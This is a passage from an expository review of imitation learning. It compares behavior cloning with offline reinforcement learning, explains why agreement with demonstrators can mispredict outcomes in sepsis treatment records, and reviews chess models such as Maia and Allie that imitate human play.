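Kumar and colleagues also found a condition under which rewards help even when the recordings visit each situation as often as the best policy would. They call a situation non-critical if many actions are nearly as good as the best one (worse by at most ε/T) and the rest are clearly worse. Most of a grasping task is non-critical, while every step of a walk along a cliff is critical.

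The theorem requires that critical situations make up at most 1/T of steps under any policy, or about one step per run. In that case, a suitable offline method has a loss no greater than cloning's, up to constant factors. At the other steps, many actions are good enough. The offline method quickly learns this from the rewards and only has to pick one of those actions, whereas cloning uses data to learn the demonstrator's particular choices. At the critical steps, the two methods do equally well.

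An agent can therefore disagree with the demonstrator at most steps with almost no loss in performance. However, the proof assumes that the recordings contain enough examples of every action in every situation, and real demonstrations by a skilled person never do.

#### Results with expert recordings

Kumar and colleagues compared cloning with CQL on simulated tasks. The Adroit tasks use recordings of people controlling a robot hand, while the maze and grasping tasks use scripted demonstrators. Scores in the table are percentages.

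| Task | Cloning | CQL, default settings | CQL, tuned on recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, then grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 |
| Close, open, then grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 |
| Pick, place, open, then grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 |
| Medium maze | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 |
| Medium maze, varied starting points | 55.2 | 19.0 | 67.0 |
| Large maze | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hammer a nail (Adroit) | 71.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 |
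| Open a door (Adroit) | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 |
| Turn a pen (Adroit) | 73.0 | 64.0 | 74.1 |

CQL did worse than cloning on eight of these nine tasks until the researchers tuned it. They used only the recordings for tuning, and the tuned version clearly outperformed cloning on the grasping tasks. They also gave cloning an advantage by reporting its best saved copy. But the evidence is much weaker for tasks demonstrated by people. On three Adroit tasks, CQL and cloning differed by 1 to 7 points in either direction, with three training runs per method, and on a fourth, every method scored zero.

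Training on imperfect recordings helped CQL far more than tuning did. It scored 92.4%, 90.3% and 85.7% on the same three grasping tasks when trained on an equally large dataset that included failed attempts by a noisier version of the scripted demonstrator. CQL can learn from failures which actions to avoid, while a copier would learn to repeat them. CQL also beat cloning on average across seven Atari games with expert recordings, and by a wider margin with noisy ones.

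### Later comparisons

Guillen-Perez found a much larger advantage in driving. He trained agents on about 200,000 recorded Waymo scenarios and tested them in simulation on 1,000 new ones. The best cloned agent and the CQL agent used the same data and the same kind of network.

| Result | Cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.3% | 54.4% |
| Collisions | 31.1% | 4.1% |
| Leaving the road | 0.7% | 0.0% |

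The cloned agent had a low error in predicting the driver's next action, yet in one dense traffic scene it ended up driving in circles. CQL had information that cloning lacked, because Guillen-Perez wrote a reward that favored following the route and penalized near-collisions and jerky driving. The result therefore shows the value of a well-chosen reward as much as the value of the learning method. CQL's success rate is slightly higher than the 53.2% of runs that completed the goal, so "success" can't strictly require reaching the goal. One independent researcher's experiment with one reward doesn't establish how large CQL's advantage would be elsewhere.

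Studies of robot arms limit the claim. *MAC-v2* (Park and Levine, 2026) compared cloning with several offline methods on near-expert demonstrations. On LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks, cloning succeeded 80% of the time and the three best offline methods 77%, 78% and 80%, while two older offline methods almost never succeeded. On the hardest of three Robomimic tasks, the paper's own method reached 72% and cloning 68%, a small difference given how much the results varied between training runs.

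The better offline methods all start from a cloned policy. In MAC-v2, for example, the cloned policy proposes several action sequences, and the agent carries out the one with the highest estimated value. Park and Levine explain that most LIBERO-10 demonstrations show only one way to do a task, so the proposals are similar and choosing between them gains little. On a benchmark with more varied recordings, choosing by value over long simulated futures helped a great deal. Their method solved one set of puzzles 95% of the time, compared with 22% for the best earlier offline method.

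*When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) describes offline reinforcement learning as better suited to large, possibly flawed datasets than to curated robot demonstrations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that cloning alone performs about as well as many popular offline methods if the policy can represent several ways of acting. Cloning may therefore have trailed offline methods in older comparisons partly because the cloned policies averaged incompatible actions.

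The largest result in cloning's favor comes from NetHack, a dungeon game in which a run can last thousands of steps. *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues, 2023) lists scores of 56 for CQL, 201 for another offline method, and 7,784 for its own cloned agent. The comparison isn't equal, because that agent came from a large increase in model size and data, but two earlier cloned agents also beat both offline methods, with scores of 1,058 and 1,974. A method that learns from rewards can still do worse than cloning if it can't turn those rewards into reliable values.

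### Choosing settings by action error

Developers also use agreement to choose hyperparameters, the settings of a training method, such as network size or learning rate. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, tested how well this works when no reward is available. They trained more than 10,000 agents on nine simulated tasks, five with walking or running bodies and four with a robot hand. They used behavior cloning and two other methods, which let the agent practice in the simulator and reward it for resembling the demonstrator.

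One study simulated a developer who tries 25 settings and keeps the agent with the best score on a substitute for the true reward. It repeated this many times for each substitute and measured how well the chosen agents did the task. Choosing by action error gave mixed results. For some combinations of task and method, the chosen agent achieved at least 75% of the demonstrator's reward, but choosing by a score called state divergence gave better agents for all three methods.

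State divergence is measured by running the agent and comparing the situations it reaches with those in the demonstrations. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one collection must move to turn it into the other. If a cloned walker stumbles and spends the rest of its run on the ground, the distance is large, even if its actions match the demonstrator's perfectly in every recorded situation. Agents chosen for low state divergence earned about as much reward as the demonstrator on average. Closed-loop runs can therefore improve the choice of agent even when no one can score the outcome.

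Measuring action error on held-out demonstrations instead of the training ones made little difference, so the problem with this metric was evidently not just that networks memorize their training data.

Action error also favored behavior cloning over other methods. When Hussenot and colleagues used it to choose the training method as well as the settings, the selected agents performed about as well as behavior cloning, even where another method was better. Cloning minimizes action error directly, so it tends to have the lowest action error. The same bias would affect a comparison between cloning and offline reinforcement learning.

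Imitation methods are sensitive to the choice of settings. Cloning earned 43% of the demonstrator's reward with a four-legged walker when its settings were chosen on the door-opening task, and 91% when they were chosen on the walker itself.

An offline score can work better for a narrower decision. *DataMIL* (2025) used an offline score to choose which recordings a robot policy should learn from. On four simulated tasks, the resulting policies were only slightly less successful than those trained on recordings chosen using the policy's actual runs, and they did much better than policies trained on all the data.

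### Loss and score in games

Tuyls and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that agreement can predict outcomes. They trained models to imitate expert programs in eight Atari games and the program AutoAscend in NetHack, for which they collected about 55 billion samples of play. The models ranged from 1,000 to 5 million parameters in Atari and from 200,000 to 200 million in NetHack. The researchers measured each model's log loss on held-out runs and then had it play.

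As training computation increased, log loss fell and the game score rose along smooth curves. Taking the model with the lowest loss at each level of computation, they fitted the relation between loss L and average score R as

R = 1 / (a × (1/L)^δ + b)

with a, b and δ fitted separately for each game. Loss and score were highly correlated in every game. In Atari, the scores reached or closely approached the demonstrator's.

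This study also partly answers the objection to the Waymo result that extra computation could improve loss and driving separately. Tuyls and colleagues trained models of many sizes with the same amount of computation. Models that were too small or too large had higher loss and lower game scores, and the two curves were nearly mirror images. Loss was therefore informative about game scores even when computation was equal.

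For 40 billion samples of NetHack, the fitted curves put the best model size at 138 million parameters for loss but only 32 million for score. A second way of fitting the curves gave more similar growth rates for the two best sizes, so the size of this gap is uncertain. Still, a developer who picks the model with the lowest loss may not get the best player.

Several features of these games favor agreement as a measure. The demonstrators were programs, which are more consistent than people, and the games award points often, so the score reflects many small successes. The relationship could differ for a task with a single outcome, such as whether a payment reaches the supplier. In NetHack, scores also leveled off well below the demonstrator's. The best agent scored 7,784 points, 45% of the recordings' average for the same character. One likely reason is that the agent lacked information, since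 the loss kept falling as the researchers let the model see more past steps, up to about 4,000.

#### Within one recipe and between recipes

Tuyls and colleagues used one network design, one set of demonstrations and one training method for each game. Their result and the Waymo result can both hold even though agreement misranked Dauner and colleagues' planners, because the average disagreement does more harm with some combinations of design, demonstrations and training method than with others.

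Suppose two recipes produce agents for the 50-step payment task. With the first, 10% of disagreements are fatal, because most are harmless alternatives such as pressing Tab. With the second, 50% are fatal. In both cases, disagreements occur at random and the nonfatal ones do no harm.

| Agreement | Success, 10% of disagreements fatal | Success, 50% fatal |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 82% | 36% |
| 98% | 90% | 61% |
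| 99% | 95% | 78% |

Higher agreement always means higher success within a column, but an agent with 99% agreement can do worse than one with 96% in another column. Making a model larger or adding similar data often removes harmful and harmless disagreements in similar proportions, so the agent stays in its column. Changing the network, the inputs or how the agent carries out actions can move it to another. Developers have to measure the size of the harm in closed-loop runs, and they can't assume that the result for one recipe holds for the next.

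Even within one training recipe, the relationship between loss and success depends on what changes. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, trained simulated robots on scripted movements designed to resemble human ones. As training went on, held-out loss got worse while success generally stayed level or rose. The policies were much less successful at the point of lowest loss than at the end of training. Action error followed success more closely, but it stopped improving after about 200,000 training steps while success kept rising.

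More data didn't always help either. In two tasks, policies trained on 30,000 or 50,000 demonstrations did slightly worse than policies trained on 10,000 from the same source. The effect persisted across several independently drawn datasets and with larger networks. The researchers suspect that a policy that memorizes can follow the nearest recorded movement closely and so stay in familiar situations, but they haven't tested this directly.

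### Estimating outcomes from logs

Sometimes a developer can't safely run the agent at all. A hospital has records of what its doctors did and who survived, and it wants to know how patients would have fared under a different treatment policy. Importance weighting estimates this by giving more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the new policy would, particularly where doctors rarely do so:

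estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ

wᵢ = product over all steps t of π(aₜ | sₜ) / β(aₜ | sₜ)

Rᵢ is the outcome for patient i, n is the number of patients, π is the new policy, and β is the probability that doctors would choose the recorded action. If the new policy always recommends one fixed action, a single mismatch with the doctors' recorded actions reduces a patient's weight to zero.

In a hypothetical hospital, 900 patients have mild illness and 100 have severe illness. Doctors withhold a drug from 95% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones. Whether or not they get the drug, 5% of the mild cases and 40% of the severe ones die. The hospital is considering a policy of never giving the drug.

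| Patients | Number | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor agreed with the policy | 875 | 51 | 5.8% |
| Doctor disagreed | 125 | 34 | 27.4% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 85 | 8.5% |

Adopting the policy would save no lives, even though it agrees with doctors 87.5% of the time and patients treated in line with it died far less often. Doctors gave the drug mainly to severe cases, so the patients whose doctors disagreed with the policy were sicker to begin with.

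Importance weighting corrects for this if the records show who was severely ill. Each mild case in the first row then counts 1/0.95 times, or about 1.05, and each severe case counts 1/0.2 times, or 5. This gives the correct estimate of 8.5%. If the records don't show severity, every patient in the first row gets the same weight of 1/0.875, and the estimate is still 5.8%.

#### Long records

With many decisions per patient, complete matches become rare. If a fixed policy matches 90% of doctors' choices, independently at each step, the share of 50-step records that match throughout is

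0.9^50 ≈ 0.005

That leaves about 5 of 1,000 records. If doctors choose the policy's action with probability 0.9 at every step, each of those records has a weight of about 194, and the rest have a weight of zero. Suppose 15% of patients would die under the new policy. There is a 44% chance that none of the five died, which would make the estimated mortality zero.

If the mismatches are concentrated in a few patients, more records match the policy completely, but they are less useful. For example, if all the disagreement is confined to 100 patients, the other 900 records match, but they contain no information about the patients whom the policy would treat differently.

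Researchers often divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased. Brant, Kennedy and colleagues (2021) used this version in *Machine learning-guided early treatment of sepsis* to compare a learned policy with doctors. Their records covered each patient from arrival until 48 hours after sepsis began, in four-hour steps with 25 possible dose combinations at each step. Over 12 steps, a fixed policy that matched 60% of doctors' choices would match only about 2 complete records in 1,000.

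### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the right balance. In 2018, Komorowski and others published the AI Clinician, a system that used reinforcement learning to learn doses from hospital records. Their follow-up, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), describes the system as a demonstration that the method can produce useful recommendations.

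The system learned from 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, it divides each patient's record into four-hour blocks, assigns each block to one of 750 states and suggests doses of fluids and a vasopressor.

The sepsis model generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. According to the summary in *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, survival was highest among patients whose actual doses were closest to the recommended ones and fell as the difference grew. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a similar pattern for a different sepsis model.

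*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* took the lower mortality to suggest that such dosing exceeds "by many-fold the lifetime experience of human clinicians" in improving outcomes. But the useless never-treat policy in the example above produces the same pattern. The AI Clinician's 750 states adjust for part of the difference in severity because they group patients with similar measurements, but doctors also respond to things the measurements leave out, such as how a patient looks or whether an infection is responding to treatment. If they give unusual doses to patients who worry them, those patients will die more often even if the doses are right.

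#### Agreement and disagreement with doctors

High agreement is easy to achieve when one choice dominates. In the records used by *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, doctors avoided vasopressors about 85% of the time. A program that never recommended vasopressors would match the doctors in about 85% of cases without using any information about the patient, but it would fail every patient who needed them.

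Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, learned policies consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Doctors gave them to such patients only about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. The policies may have found patients whom doctors undertreated, or doctors and families may have decided to stop aggressive treatment, which would not show up in blood pressure readings.

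Individual outcomes can't settle such cases. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to this kind of advice, notes that the effect of a treatment on any one sepsis patient is largely unknowable. It also cites an estimate that systems like the AI Clinician could reduce mortality from about 13% to about 5%, but an estimate from records depends on the records containing everything that influenced the doctors' choices.

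A later study of AI recommendations and explanations used 24 patient scenarios to test how the AI Clinician's suggestions affect what doctors prescribe. The scenarios were chosen to include cases where the system agreed with the recorded treatment and cases where it didn't. This kind of experiment can show whether doctors follow the advice, but not whether patients live longer because of it.

An editorial, *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine*, makes a similar point about another model for giving fluids in sepsis. Patients who received close to the recommended volume had the lowest mortality, but the editorial describes the model's usefulness as limited because researchers hadn't tested it on new patients. The most direct test would randomly assign patients to doctors who receive the model's advice or doctors who don't. Randomization would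 make the two groups equally sick on average, including in ways that no record captures. Agreement with past doctors can still help decide whether a system is ready for such a trial, since a recommendation far outside normal practice should be reviewed before anyone follows it.

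## Rated games: chess models that predict human moves

Researchers can test a chess model by having it play, whereas hospital records can't show directly what would have happened under a different policy. Lichess, a free chess website, publishes its users' games move by move, so researchers can count how often a model picks the move a person played. The same model can then play people on the site, where every game has a clear result and a mistake harms no one. Chess players also have ratings, which put the results of different models on a common scale.

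### How ratings measure results

The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a number based on past results. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. The difference between two ratings predicts the average score when the players meet:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Equal players expect to score 50%. A player who is 200 points ahead expects 76%, and one who is 400 points ahead expects 91%. After each game, the rating moves toward the result:

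new rating = old rating + K × (score − expected score)

K sets the size of the adjustment. With K = 20, a 1500-rated player gains 15 points for beating someone rated 1700 but only 5 for beating someone rated 1300. Lichess uses Glicko-2, a system derived from Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

Researchers can also calculate a performance rating from a set of games. They take the opponents' average rating and add the rating difference that would predict the player's score. A player who scores 75% against opponents with an average rating of 2000 has a performance rating of about 2190.

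Ratings only compare players within the same pool. Lichess keeps separate ratings for fast and slow games, and chess programs that play mainly against each other have their own scales.

### Predicting moves and winning games

In 2020, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* compared three families of chess program on how often they picked the move a human had played. Stockfish searched ahead and judged the resulting positions by rules that experts had written. Leela used a neural network that had learned by playing against itself. Maia used a similar network trained on human games. Each of the nine versions of Maia was trained on 12 million games between players in a single 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900.

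The researchers tested every program on nine sets of about 500,000 positions each, one set for each rating band. They left out each player's first five moves, which many people know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. The table shows each program's highest match rate on any of the nine sets.

| Program | Highest match with human moves |
|---|---|
| Leela, internal rating 1000 | 26.3% |
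| Leela, internal rating 2200 | 37.1% |
| Leela, internal rating 3200 | 46.0% |
| Stockfish, search depth 1 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, search depth 5 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, search depth 15 | 41.1% |
| Maia, trained on 1100-rated players | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on 1900-rated players | 52.9% |

Among the Leela versions, stronger ones matched human moves more often. The pattern was less regular for Stockfish, which plays better with a deeper search but matched fewer moves at depth 5 than at depth 1. Depths 11, 13 and 15 matched at almost the same rate, although they differ considerably in strength. Match rate is an even poorer guide to strength across program families, because the Maia trained on 1100-rated players matched human moves more often than a version of Leela that no human could beat.

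The pattern for Leela doesn't hold on every set of games either. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) tested Leela versions labeled 1500, 2200 and 3200 on a different set, and all three matched about 44% of human moves.

DeepMind had also found in Go that the better predictor of human moves can be the weaker player. For its AlphaGo Zero project in 2017, it trained one network to predict moves in human games and another of the same design by self-play. The network trained on human games predicted professional players' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of the start of training.

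#### Maia-2 and Maia-3

The nine original Maias were independent models, so their predictions could change erratically from one rating to the next. For the same position, they might predict the correct move for 1300-rated players, a blunder for 1400-rated players, and the correct move again for 1500-rated players. Maia-2 replaced them with a single model that takes both players' ratings as input. The probability it assigned to the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27% of randomly sampled positions, compared with 1% for the original models.

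Maia-2 also predicted moves better than the original Maia models, matching 53.3% of human moves on Tang and colleagues' test set, against 51.4% for the best original Maia. The geometric mean of the probability given to the human's move rose from 21% to 25%, equivalent to a fall in log loss from about 1.54 to 1.40.

Maia-3 brought a larger improvement in 2026. Monroe and colleagues compared the models on 884,049 positions from fast games. The original Maias matched the human move in 51.6% of positions, Maia-2 in 52.0% and Maia-3 in 57.1%. The gain was largest for very strong players, up to 5 percentage points over the best earlier model that didn't search ahead. For weak and intermediate players, agreement seems to level off at around 50%, probably because their choices vary too much to predict.

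None of these figures measures how well Maia-3 plays, and Monroe and colleagues don't report its playing strength. CSSLab's published instructions, *Maia-3*, explain how to set the rating the model should imitate but don't give the model's own rating. The lab's model card, *Maia3 79M*, describes it as "not intended for maximum playing strength."

Monroe and colleagues report Elo figures only for models with the same architecture but a different demonstrator. They trained these models to predict the moves Leela makes when it searches ahead, so the models imitated a superhuman player. They then had four small versions play each other, with 200 games per pairing.

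| How the model represents positions on the board | Match with Leela's moves | Elo, relative to the first model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for each square | 56.6% | 0 |
| New method, smaller model | 57.0% | −4 |
| Code for the distance between squares | 57.5% | +40 |
| New method | 58.5% | +83 |

Here, models with higher agreement also had higher ratings, except that the two weakest were too close to separate, since each rating is uncertain by 18 points either way. This is probably because Leela is much stronger than its imitators, so a model that disagrees with Leela is usually making a mistake, whereas a model that disagrees with an 1100-rated player may well have found a better move.

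### Allie's games against people

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, measured both move agreement and game results for a model called Allie. They trained it without a chess engine, on 91 million human blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for all their moves. Allie uses the moves so far and the players' ratings to predict the next move, how long a person would think about it, and who will win.

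The researchers then let people on Lichess play against four versions of Allie:

- The sampling version chooses each move at random, using the probabilities it predicts for a player with the opponent's rating.
- The top-move version always plays the move it considers most probable for a 2500-rated player.
- The fixed-search version explores 50 possible continuations before each move.
- The adaptive-search version also explores 50 on average, but more when a person would think for longer.

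They also entered the original Maias, choosing the one closest to the opponent's rating. In total, 2,412 people played 7,483 games. The last two columns of the table give each system's performance rating against weak and very strong players.

| System | Match with human moves | Against 1100-rated players | Against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampling | 55.7% | 1134 | 2136 |
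| Allie, top move | Not reported | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, fixed search | 55.9% | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 55.9% | 1196 | 2528 |

Adding adaptive search to the sampling version raised its agreement with human moves by only 0.2 percentage points, but raised its performance rating against 2500-rated players by 392 points. Its score against these players rose from about 11% to slightly more than half. The two versions didn't play each other, but a 392-point gap corresponds to an expected score of about 90% for the stronger one.

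The two search versions are an even clearer example because they match human moves equally often and use the same amount of computation on average. The adaptive version still performed 210 rating points better against 2500-rated players, a gap that corresponds to an expected score of 77% for the higher-rated side.

Conversely, a large difference in agreement came with almost no difference in strength. Allie's sampling version matched human moves 4.1 percentage points more often than Maia did, but the two performed almost identically against 2500-rated players.

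Chance is unlikely to explain the largest gaps. If the games were spread evenly over the five systems and eight rating groups, each performance rating would come from about 190 games and be uncertain by roughly 50 to 80 points either way. The uncertainty is probably greater in the highest rating groups, where fewer opponents are available. Chance could therefore more easily explain the 124-point gap between the sampling and top-move versions than the gaps of 210 and 392 points.

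#### How search changes the moves

Allie's search repeatedly tries out a sequence of moves from the current position, then predicts who would win from where the sequence ends. Moves that lead to good positions become more attractive. The program also limits how far its choices can move away from human ones. In effect, it looks for the move probabilities π that maximize

Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − λ × KL(π ‖ p)

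Q(a) is the estimated result after move a, and p is the set of probabilities that Allie predicts for a human player. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π is from p, and λ sets the penalty for that difference. When two moves lead to similar results, the penalty favors the one a human is more likely to play. When that move loses a piece, its low estimated result can outweigh the penalty for avoiding it.

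Adaptive search sets the number of continuations in proportion to how long a person is predicted to think. The predicted times had a correlation of 0.70 with the actual times. People tend to think longer at critical moments, so adaptive search searches more where a mistake would be serious.

A model's playing strength can change a lot while its agreement with human moves barely changes. In a game where each side makes 40 moves, a gain of 0.2 percentage points in agreement amounts to about one additional matched move every 12 games. Search can also replace a blunder with a good move when the human played neither. Agreement then stays the same, although the change may decide the game. Zhang and colleagues report that, without search, their models lost pieces in ways that strong players don't.

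The average match also covers players of all ratings, but search helped most with the strongest. The adaptive version matched players rated 2300 or higher better than the sampling version did. If these players supplied a fifth of the test positions and accounted for the whole gain, their match would have improved by one percentage point. Scoring strong players separately would therefore have shown more clearly that search was useful. It still wouldn't have distinguished the two search versions, whose match was almost the same.

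Opponents often complained that Allie blundered late in the game, yet that was when it matched human moves most often. Many endgame moves are easy to predict, and a model with a high average match rate can still make an occasional disastrous error. The complaints are weaker evidence than the results, though, because the players knew they were facing a computer and may have looked for flaws.

#### Skill calibration error

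A model meant to play like a 1500-rated person should score about half the points against 1500-rated people. Zhang and colleagues measured how closely each system achieved this. They divided the opponents into groups spanning 200 rating points and calculated, for each group,

skill calibration error = |system's performance rating − average rating of the opponents|

An error of zero means an even contest. A system that is 100 points too strong has the same error as one that is 100 points too weak.

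| System | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | 146 | 336 |
| Allie, sampling | 127 | 351 |
| Allie, top move | 328 | 677 |
| Allie, fixed search | 80 | 166 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 |

The top-move version had the worst calibration because it always imitated a 2500-rated player and so won nearly every game against beginners. The sampling version was roughly an even match for players rated below 2100 but far too weak for those above 2400.

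A system can be well calibrated without playing like a person. A program could mix perfect moves with random blunders until it scored 50%, and people would find its play very strange. Calibration tests whether the results are human-like, so a developer who also wants human-like individual moves has to measure move-matching too.

#### When search lowers agreement

Search can reduce agreement with human moves. In the original Maia work, adding a search of just ten continuations lowered the model's match rate by 5 to 10 percentage points. The Allie researchers consider the penalty for departing from human play essential to avoiding this drop.

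Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) found an even larger drop in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*. They adapted Maia-2 to imitate each of 16 chess champions, including Fischer and Kasparov. Adding a search of 100 continuations cut the average rate at which the models matched the champions' moves from 45.5% to 26.3%.

But on a broader measure of style, the version with search was closer to the champions. The researchers placed each move on a two-dimensional map according to how it changed the board, then compared the distributions of the model's and the player's moves. The measure runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Search lowered it from 0.141 to 0.101, while two separate sets of the same player's games differed by 0.046 on average.

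This may mean that the model chose the kinds of moves a champion would play, but at different moments. Sogliuzzo and colleagues caution that search may have spread the moves more evenly over the map, which could lower the measure without making the style more accurate. They didn't measure how well the adapted models played.

### Imitators that outplay their demonstrators

The Maia trained on 1100-rated players is stronger than they are. Undated Lichess pages list its rating as 1459 in blitz and 1642 in rapid, a slower format. In the Allie study, the Maias had a performance rating of 1251 against players rated about 1100. All three figures are well above 1100, but they come from different opponents and formats, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

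The published Maia models always play the move to which they assign the highest probability. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* compares playing the model trained on games between 1100-rated players to playing a committee of such players. Each member makes mistakes, but they often make different ones, so the most popular move can be better than a typical member's choice.

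Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the other 60% split evenly among six different errors. A model that has learned these proportions perfectly can use them in two ways.

| How the model chooses | Top-1 match | Log loss | Plays the best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from the human proportions | 40% | 1.75 | 40% |
| Always takes the most probable move | 40% | 1.75 | 100% |

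Both agents make the same predictions, so they get the same scores. If a game contains five positions like this, the sampling agent gets all five right only 1% of the time, while the other agent always does.

Developers can also choose something in between by setting a temperature, τ, which changes each probability p to

p^(1/τ) / (sum of the same quantity over all moves)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lowering it to 0.5 raises the probability of the best move in the example from 40% to 73%, and lowering it to 0.25 raises that probability to 98%.

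Always playing the most popular move can be worse than sampling from human moves when players share a mistake. If 30% of players find the best move but 40% choose the same wrong one, a model that samples moves in those proportions is right 30% of the time, while one that always plays the most popular move is never right. Anderson and colleagues give an example of a tempting but wrong pawn move that, according to the Maias' predictions, players stop making only at a rating of about 1500. A model that imitates weaker players and always plays their most popular move would make that mistake every time.

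#### When an imitator can beat every player it learned from

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model can do better than the best of its demonstrators. They assume that every move in every position has a fixed reward, that k players contribute equally to the data, and that the model learns their combined move probabilities exactly. If the model samples from those probabilities, its average reward is

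R(model) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(playerᵢ)

Before the sampling temperature is lowered, the model's expected reward is the average of the players' own rewards, so it can't be higher than the best player's. Lowering the temperature far enough lets the model beat every player if, and only if, always taking the most probable move would do so.

The paper proves that this happens in two cases. In one, a single player usually chooses the best move but sometimes picks one at random. The random errors are spread over many moves, so the best move remains the most probable.

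In the other, several players are each perfect in one kind of position and choose at random elsewhere. Imagine one player who has mastered openings and another who has mastered endgames, with 30 legal moves in every position. If half of the test positions are openings and half are endgames, each player finds the best move about 52% of the time. A model that samples from their combined choices also finds it 52% of the time. But in every position the best move has a probability of 52% and each of the others less than 2%, so a model that picks the most probable move always finds the best one.

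The theorem treats the test positions as given, so it doesn't account for distribution shift in real games.

#### Testing the theorem with weak players

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested their theory by training models only on Lichess games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. They gave the models each game as a string of text, without ratings. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, with Lichess ratings of about 1550, 1840 and 2140.

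The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of roughly 1450 to 1500 at a temperature close to zero, but they did not surpass their demonstrators at a temperature of 1. The networks were the same at both temperatures, so the difference came from how they chose moves.

To see where the gain came from, the researchers examined 100 games by the model trained on the weakest players. Lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly 0 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. It also raised the model's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.2 percentage points per move. The gain in winning chance was small in most positions and more than 5 points in a few, so a few critical moves contributed much of the improvement, as in Allie's games.

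The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers suggest that these players' choices varied less, leaving fewer individual errors to cancel out. In positions that occurred often enough to measure, the variety of moves did fall as the rating limit rose. But the comparison covers only three models, and most positions after about the sixteenth move occur only once in the data, too rarely to measure variety.

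Allie shows the same limit at a much higher level of play. Even the version that always played its top move had a performance rating of 2260 against 2500-rated players, although it was imitating players of their strength. Taking the most popular move removes mistakes that players make individually, but it doesn't replace the calculation that strong players do before they move. Allie needed search to match them.

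### Knowledge retained under weak play

An imitator can also play worse than its network allows. When Maia-2 receives a low rating as input, it predicts the blunders that weak players make. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether the low rating also removes the information needed to find better moves.

Researchers trained a simple classifier for each of 172 chess concepts, such as a threatened piece or a fork, to detect the concept from Maia-2's internal activity. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time whether Maia-2 was imitating a beginner or an expert, and those trained at one rating also worked well at the others. The network therefore represents the threats on the board even when it predicts a move that ignores them.

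The researchers then retrained only the output layer, which turns this internal activity into a choice of move and contains 8.2% of the model's parameters. They trained a separate output layer for each of 71 concepts, using the best move as the correct answer, and tested it on new positions involving the same concept.

| Rating given to Maia-2 | Best move, original output layer | Best move, retrained output layer |
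|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 91.2% |

To test whether the new layers had learned to correct the low-rating activity because they saw it during training, Jiao and colleagues trained another set using only activity produced at the highest rating. These layers still found the best move 80.0% of the time when the input rating was below 1200. In a separate test, the researchers left the output layer unchanged and amplified internal features linked to the relevant concept, which raised the rate of finding the best move from 14.4% to 42.7%. Amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%.

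#### What the choice of positions limits

Jiao and colleagues selected positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but plays the best move from some higher rating upward. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. About 1.15 million positions qualified. For the retraining, they used only positions containing a concept that the best move dealt with and the blunder did not.

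Maia-2 solves every test position when imitating strong players, so the results don't show whether it retains knowledge in positions that it fails at every rating. The original accuracy is also low partly by design, because the test includes only positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at the lowest rating.

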